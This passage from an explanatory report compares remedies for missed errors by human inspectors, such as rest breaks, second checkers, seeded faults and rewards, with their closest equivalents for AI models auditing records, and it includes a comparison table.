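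Examples in the prompt are the closest equivalent to feedback that teaches an inspector what faults look like. They could improve d′ if the model doesn't understand part of the standard, such as which differences between a supplier's name and the register are harmless. The probe-trial results are a reason to include examples of every important kind of fault, although models may generalise from them differently than people do.

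Examples can also shift the threshold for flagging an error in the wrong direction. When the context included one finished audit and repair, the models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested were less likely to flag errors in a different solution. A company should therefore test a prompt with and without its examples on the same seeded faults and correct records.

The table compares the main remedies for people with their closest equivalents for models.

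| Remedy | Evidence on people | How it works | Evidence on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest breaks | Help in some laboratory tasks; mixed results at work | Restore attention | A pause changes nothing in the context |
| Shorter sessions or smaller batches | Help most when work is fast and the task sets the pace | Limit fatigue in people; remove other items and earlier verdicts for models | Help with hard items and very large batches; little average gain on easy items below about 100 |
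| More time per item | Helps up to a point | Allows a fuller search | More reasoning usually helps; slower computing does not |
| Second checker | More cancers found and fewer recalls in breast screening | Catches faults that only one checker misses | Helps less than independence would predict; measured correlations are mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| One named person or agent in charge | Bystanders help less when others are present | Stops each from relying on the others | A safety lead helped teams of Claude agents, though not equally on every task |
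| Opposite reading order | No gain among 1.2 million women | Spreads late errors over different items | Order changes verdicts; a reversed second pass is untested |
| Seeded faults to measure misses | Airports use them routinely | Supply items with known answers | Work the same way; about 140 measure a 10% miss rate to within 5 points |
| Seeded faults to improve detection | Hit rates rose by 6 to 8 points, but only for similar faults | Make faults seem more common and guide the search | Untested in long sessions; cannot work across separate calls |
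| Bursts of common faults with feedback | Fewer misses, more false alarms; sometimes better d′ | Loosen the threshold and may teach the standard | Examples may teach the standard but can also make models more lenient |
| Rewards | Brief improvement in vigilance tasks | Increase effort or make misses more costly | A cut-off on the model's scores can replace the change in threshold, if the scores are informative |
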